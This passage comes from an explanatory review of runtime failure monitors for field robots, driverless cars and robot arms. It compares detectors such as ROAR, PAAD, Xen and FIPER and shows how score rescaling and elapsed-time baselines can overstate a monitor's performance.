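Graph Fusion uses a graph neural network to combine the sensors' data. The network treats the sensors as connected points and weights the connections by how reliable each sensor is.

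ROAR has the best average scores of the competing methods, but its lead over PAAD is small. Their average PR-AUC differs by 0.010, less than the 0.027 gap between PAAD's best run and its average. ROAR's lead in F1-score is larger (0.035), though it did slightly better on that measure without its occlusion estimates. Removing memory had a clearer effect, cutting the average F1-score from 0.639 to 0.542. For a cheap robot, the most useful result may be that the camera-only version came close to PAAD without a LiDAR.

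The repeated runs also cast some doubt on the 2022 results. PAAD averaged 0.790 and 0.604, below its original scores of 0.828 and 0.645, and even its best run scored lower than the original on both measures. ROAR's average PR-AUC is also below PAAD's original score. The 2022 paper reports a single score for each method, so a favourable training run may explain part of the difference. PAAD still beats CNN-LSTM and NMFNet in the new comparison, though the smaller differences between versions of PAAD, such as the 0.007 in F1-score between the two ways of drawing the path, could easily be due to chance.

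The evidence that ROAR copes when both sensors are blocked consists of example sequences. In one real sequence, PAAD and a version of ROAR with its memory erased both predicted a failure in a clear lane, but the full ROAR did not. In another, Schreiber and colleagues artificially blanked out both sensors for the last three frames, about one second of driving. PAAD predicted an imminent failure and ROAR did not, although the probability of failure it predicted rose as the blackout continued. This rise is sensible because a robot that has seen nothing for several seconds has reached ground it knows little about. Schreiber and colleagues did not count how many false alarms the memory prevents across all the moments when both sensors are blocked, and they did not repeat PAAD's real-time test with ROAR.

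ROAR still learns from labelled failures, so a new kind of robot or crop would require new recordings of failures. Schreiber and colleagues name this as its main limitation. They suggest a detector that needs few or no failure labels, for example one that learns to reconstruct normal readings and flags a possible failure when the reconstruction is poor.

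## 2024–2026: learning without failure labels and testing early warnings

Labelled failures are easy to collect on a farm, where every reset of a stuck robot supplies one, but a car would have to crash or nearly crash to supply the same data. In *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2024), Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore built Xen (short for "expert ensemble"), a monitor for road driving that learns only from video of normal driving.

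Road accidents also vary so much that no set of labelled examples can be complete. Ji and colleagues cite an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The driverless car ran over her and stopped on top of her. A training set of past accidents would probably contain nothing similar.

Xen gives a high score to anything that does not fit the patterns of normal driving, so in principle it can flag kinds of accidents that nobody has recorded. But unusual scenes are often harmless, and Xen has no examples of accidents from which to learn the difference.

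### Three experts on normal driving

An accident can involve the car carrying the camera, other road users, and the surroundings. Ji and colleagues sorted the possible combinations into three groups and built a detector, or "expert", for each:

| Expert | Accidents it covers | What raises its score |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Those involving the camera car | A picture that it cannot predict or rebuild |
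| Interaction | Those between other road users | Two objects moving relative to each other in an unfamiliar way |
| Behaviour | Those of a single other road user, such as a car leaving the road | Predictions of an object's position that keep changing |

The scene expert has two parts. The first uses the last four frames to estimate how each part of the picture will move and predict the next frame. Its score is 10 log₁₀(e), where e is the mean squared difference between the predicted and real frames, so a tenfold increase in error adds ten points. A side impact makes the picture jump, which raises the score. But if the car rolls slowly into the one ahead, every frame is easy to predict and the score stays low. The second part therefore responds to unusual scenes instead of sudden changes, using an autoencoder that reconstructs a map of the scene's depth and motion. Ji and colleagues left out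 colour so that an unusually painted car would not raise an alarm.

The interaction expert uses the boxes that standard object-detection software draws around road users. For each pair of nearby objects, it compresses their boxes from three successive frames into four numbers, then rebuilds the boxes from those numbers. A large error means the pair is moving in a way rarely seen in normal traffic. A detector that considers one object at a time may miss two cars that are each driving smoothly but approaching each other much too fast.

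The behaviour expert predicts each object's box for the next ten frames, or one second. Any frame therefore has up to ten predictions for each object, each made at a different earlier time. These roughly agree while a car drives normally, but if it starts to skid, the newer predictions differ from the older ones. The score is the standard deviation of the predictions, measured relative to the height of the box because even a violent swerve moves a distant car by only a few pixels.

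### Combining the scores

The scene expert produces two scores and the others one each, all on different scales. Xen subtracts from each score its mean on normal training video and divides by its standard deviation there. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, then combines the four. It treats each score as a noisy reading of an underlying level and updates its estimate of that level at every frame:

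new estimate = old estimate + K × (new score − old estimate)

The final score is essentially the average of the four levels. K depends on how noisy the readings are compared with how fast the levels change. With the paper's settings, K settles at about 0.27, so one odd frame has a limited effect, and the levels take about three frames (0.3 seconds) to reflect more than half of a lasting jump in the readings.

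Xen also smooths the interaction and behaviour scores beforehand, using a low-pass filter with a 0.2 Hz cut-off. Smoothing reduces false alarms but delays warnings, which is a serious drawback for a fast car. A filter of this type takes about 1.1 seconds to register half of a sudden jump, and a car at 30 m/s travels 33 m in that time.

Averaging also weakens the signal when only one of the four scores reacts to an accident. That score must rise four times as far above normal to raise the average as much as all four rising together would.

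### The dashcam test

Ji and colleagues tested Xen on Detection of Traffic Anomaly (DoTA), a public collection of dashcam clips from several parts of the world, each containing one anomaly. They used 1,490 clips for testing and 3,275 for training, keeping only the frames before the anomaly began in the training clips. The training data therefore contained no accidents, but someone had to mark where normal driving ended in each clip. A carmaker could avoid that work by training on ordinary driving footage.

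The main measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of anomalous frames a detector flags against the share of normal frames it flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent no matter how rare anomalies are, which is not true of the PR-AUC.

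In the table, Conv-AE rebuilds video frames, AnoPred predicts the next frame, FOL predicts object positions, and FOL-Ensemble combines AnoPred with FOL. Both measures are percentages.

| Method | AUC | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| Conv-AE | 58.7 | 50.8 |
| FOL | 65.0 | 53.7 |
| AnoPred | 67.9 | 56.0 |
| FOL-Ensemble | 68.4 | 56.2 |
| Xen, scene expert only | 69.1 | 56.4 |
| Xen, scene and interaction experts | 72.5 | 58.2 |
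| Xen, all experts | 74.4 | 60.0 |
| Xen, all experts, filtering from the first frame | 75.1 | 60.5 |

The best version of Xen reached an AUC of 75.1, compared with 68.4 for the best earlier method. This version starts its Kalman filter at the first frame and assumes that driving is normal until every expert has enough frames to produce a score. The assumption suits DoTA, where clips often begin with normal driving, but Ji and colleagues expect it to matter less in longer videos. The default version's AUC of 74.4 is probably a better estimate of how Xen would perform on continuous driving.

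Most of Xen's lead comes from accidents that do not involve the camera car, where the default version scored 70.6 and FOL-Ensemble 61.3. For accidents involving the camera car, which require the fastest response, the scores were 77.3 and 73.4, respectively.

An AUC of 75 means that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one 75% of the time. This is far too low for a monitor that brakes automatically, because accidents are so rare that false alarms would greatly outnumber correct ones. Ji and colleagues report that fast driving in busy streets and abrupt lane changes can raise the score as much as an accident, and that darkness and bad weather make other road users harder to detect.

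In DoTA, an anomaly starts when the accident becomes inevitable, which is often before the impact. Some of Xen's alarms before a crash therefore count as correct even though they come too late to prevent it, though braking may still make it less severe. An alarm one second before the accident became inevitable, when the driver could still have avoided it, would be more valuable for runtime assurance but would count as false.

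### How rescaling flatters a detector

Earlier studies of video anomaly detection often rescaled the scores within each video to run from 0 to 1 before computing the AUC. Ji and colleagues show the effect with two invented videos, each with two normal frames followed by three anomalous ones:

| Video | Scores of normal frames | Scores of anomalous frames |
|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 |
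| B, original | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.6, 2.0, 1.8 |
| A, rescaled | 0, 0.5 | 0.75, 1, 0.75 |
| B, rescaled | 0.2, 0 | 0.6, 1, 0.8 |

With the original scores, any threshold low enough to catch the anomaly in video A also flags the normal frames in video B. The anomalous frame scores higher in 18 of the 24 possible pairs of an anomalous and a normal frame, which gives an AUC of 75 percent. After rescaling, it scores higher in all 24 pairs, so the detector appears perfect, with an AUC of 100 percent.

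A car cannot rescale its scores this way while driving because the highest score isn't available until the drive is over. Rescaling also gives every video a frame with a score of 1, which helps a detector when every video contains an accident. Ji and colleagues reproduced FOL's AUC to within 0.1 points under the old rules, but it fell considerably when they stopped rescaling and included test videos that earlier work had left out.

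### Known failures and unfamiliar ones

Xen gives little information about what has gone wrong. Ji and colleagues tried to infer from the experts' scores whether an accident involved the car carrying the camera. They were right for 67 percent of the accidents that involved it and 58 percent of those that didn't, compared with 50 percent for guessing. SVAE does give a cause, but only from a fixed list.

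Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, combined the two approaches for a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Two networks learn to predict the next frame of a video. One trains on 14 videos of successful readings, the other on 14 videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge.
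2. Each network gets a threshold from further videos of its own kind, set so that about 90 percent of them have a peak prediction error below it.
3. If only the success network stays below its threshold on a new video, the monitor reports a success. If only the failure network does, it reports a known failure. If neither does, it reports an unfamiliar case.

The monitor correctly classified 41 of 45 successes, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 unfamiliar cases. The robot can then choose a suitable response, such as returning later to a gauge it failed to read, or zooming in when the picture is unfamiliar because the gauge is distant and blurry. A similar design could let a field robot call for help when it wanders into the next lane, a failure that fits none of SVAE's classes. However, the unfamiliar cases in this test were mostly glare, shadows and blur, which may be easier to recognise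 than a new kind of navigation failure.

Using a stricter 95 percent threshold on recorded video, Ho and colleagues found that the monitor classified cases on average 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer could tell the outcome. At that threshold, it recognised only about three-quarters of the successes and unfamiliar cases. They reported no times for the 90 percent threshold, which should give at least as much warning because a rising score passes it first. On the real robot, each classification took about three minutes, mainly because the robot had to send its video to a remote computer.

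If a simulator can produce failures, a monitor can also learn to identify their causes without recordings of real ones. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, trained a monitor on a simulated crane with motors of varying strength. On the real crane, the monitor used only cameras and identified the weakened motor in 88 percent of cases where the weakening was within the simulated range. A weak motor is much easier to simulate than the ways a robot can get stuck in a cornfield.

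### A clock as a failure monitor

In November 2026, *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) showed that some tests of monitors for robot arms reward waiting, which, like rescaling, can overrate a monitor. The team re-ran Failure Prediction at Runtime (FIPER), a monitor published in 2025, and compared it with a clock that has no sensors. FIPER measures how unfamiliar the camera's view is and how uncertain the arm's next actions are. The clock's score is the number of steps since the run began, and the lengths of earlier successful runs determine when it raises an alarm.

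In these tests, an alarm at any point in a run counts as a prediction that the run will fail. Successful runs end as soon as the arm completes its task, while failed runs usually continue to a time limit. A timer that sets off an alarm after most successful runs would have ended can therefore detect nearly every failure.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The time-weighted version gives less credit for catching a failure the later the alarm comes.

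| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted, FIPER | Time-weighted, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock matched or exceeded FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. Its lead was largest on PushT, where every failed run lasted the full 38 steps. Both methods caught nearly all the failures there, but FIPER raised false alarms in 56 percent of the successful runs, compared with 6 percent for the clock.

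On the time-weighted measure, the clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER, and it scored clearly lower on Stacking and Pretzel. FIPER's alarms were often wrong on PushT, but the figures imply that they came about a third of the way through a failed run on average, while the clock's came almost 90 percent of the way through.

Time-weighting is only a partial safeguard. Li and colleagues calculated that the best possible rule based only on run length would score higher than FIPER on Stacking (0.646) and PushT (0.570). A stricter test compares only runs still in progress at the same moment, so a rule based only on elapsed time does no better than chance. On this test, FIPER did better than chance on Sorting and Stacking a quarter of the way to the maximum run length, but it did not do so on PushT at any moment tested.

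To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran a robot-control network called GR00T on 816 new simulated runs. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when all runs were the same length and 0.965 when successful runs stopped early.

Tests on physical robots can show the reverse effect. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) found that about 65 percent of the frames in a simulated arm's failed runs came after the failure had begun. On their physical arm, the operator stopped failing attempts early, leaving only about two seconds of each failure. With equally few runs, their monitor's AUC was 86 to 100 percent in simulation but only 60 and 70 percent on the two physical tasks.

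Elapsed time may also help on DoTA. Xen's AUC rose by 0.7 points when Ji and colleagues initialized its filter on the assumption that each clip begins with normal driving. They did not test a baseline that uses only elapsed time, so it is unclear how well one would do.

### Prediction, reliance and benefit

Li and colleagues distinguish three claims about a camera-based monitor, each of which needs its own evidence:

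- **Prediction:** the camera adds information about coming failures beyond what elapsed time and the robot's own state and actions reveal. A claim of early warning also requires measured lead times.
- **Reliance on vision:** the monitor's output actually depends on the images. Testing this means changing the images while keeping everything else the same.
- **Benefit from intervening:** acting on the alarms improves the outcome. This takes a controlled trial that includes the cost of false alarms and delays.

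Their own test of prediction used 1,248 more simulated runs. Adding images to state and action data raised the AUC by 0.35 percentage points, less than the two points they had set in advance as the threshold for a useful gain.

The clock shortcut does not apply directly to PAAD and ROAR, because their F1-scores and PR-AUCs are computed from predictions at every time step rather than one per run, and their failures do not all last until a time limit. Time since the last reset might still help predict failures, because each failure ends a stretch of autonomous driving, and it would be an easy baseline to add. PAAD did better with the camera than with the LiDAR alone, which is evidence that the images help. Neither paper includes a test with only the planned path as input, so the total contribution of the sensors is unknown.

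The larger gap in the evidence on prediction is that the published scores don't separate early warnings from late ones. They pool all ten outputs, the first of which describes the robot's present position and the last its position three seconds ahead. When a failure is nine steps away, only the last output should be high. One more should be high at each later step, until all ten are high as the failure begins. Each failure therefore gives 55 chances for a correct high output, 34 of them when the failure is no more than a second away.

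A monitor that never raised a false alarm but noticed failures only in that last second would have a recall of 34/55, or 62 percent, and an F1-score of 0.76, higher than PAAD or ROAR achieved. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published scores how well either network predicts a failure two or three seconds ahead. Reporting recall separately for each amount of time remaining before a failure would answer this, and the 2022 recordings are public.

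There is some evidence that PAAD relies on its planned-path and sensor inputs. Its predictions changed when Ji and colleagues varied the planned path in 2022, and when Schreiber and colleagues blanked out both sensors. But a reaction to blank input does not show that PAAD uses the right features of a normal image. Li and colleagues make the same point about corrupted images in general.

Neither paper tested the benefit of intervening, because no alarm ever stopped a robot. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured it for simulated robot arms by returning to the same moment of a run and trying different responses. In one test, only 14 of 66 failed runs included a moment from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the arm could also use a scripted recovery, in which it pauses, lets go of any object and backs away. In some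 other tests, the same script reduced the chances of success.

They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if its response is to stop and start again. The break-even rate, as a share of runs that would have succeeded, is

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × (time cost saved per failure) / (extra cost per false alarm)

where p is the share of runs that fail and the time saved is averaged over all failures, including missed ones. In one test, 13.7 percent of runs failed, and a simple monitor raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress. It caught 88 percent of the failures, but usually late, so its break-even rate was only 1.0 percent. Its actual rate was 7.25 percent. Even a perfect detector that identified every failure at the first step could afford no more than 3.3 percent.

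In the two main tests, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that no monitor clearly reduced costs compared with never intervening. One monitor clearly reduced them in some tests where failures were more common, including a test in which 34 percent of runs failed.

These rates do not apply to a cornfield. A failed run in the simulator only wastes time, but a field robot can damage itself or the crop, so a missed failure is more serious and more false alarms are acceptable. A comparable field trial would let PAAD stop the robot in some rows but not others, and compare damage, the number of resets and time taken.
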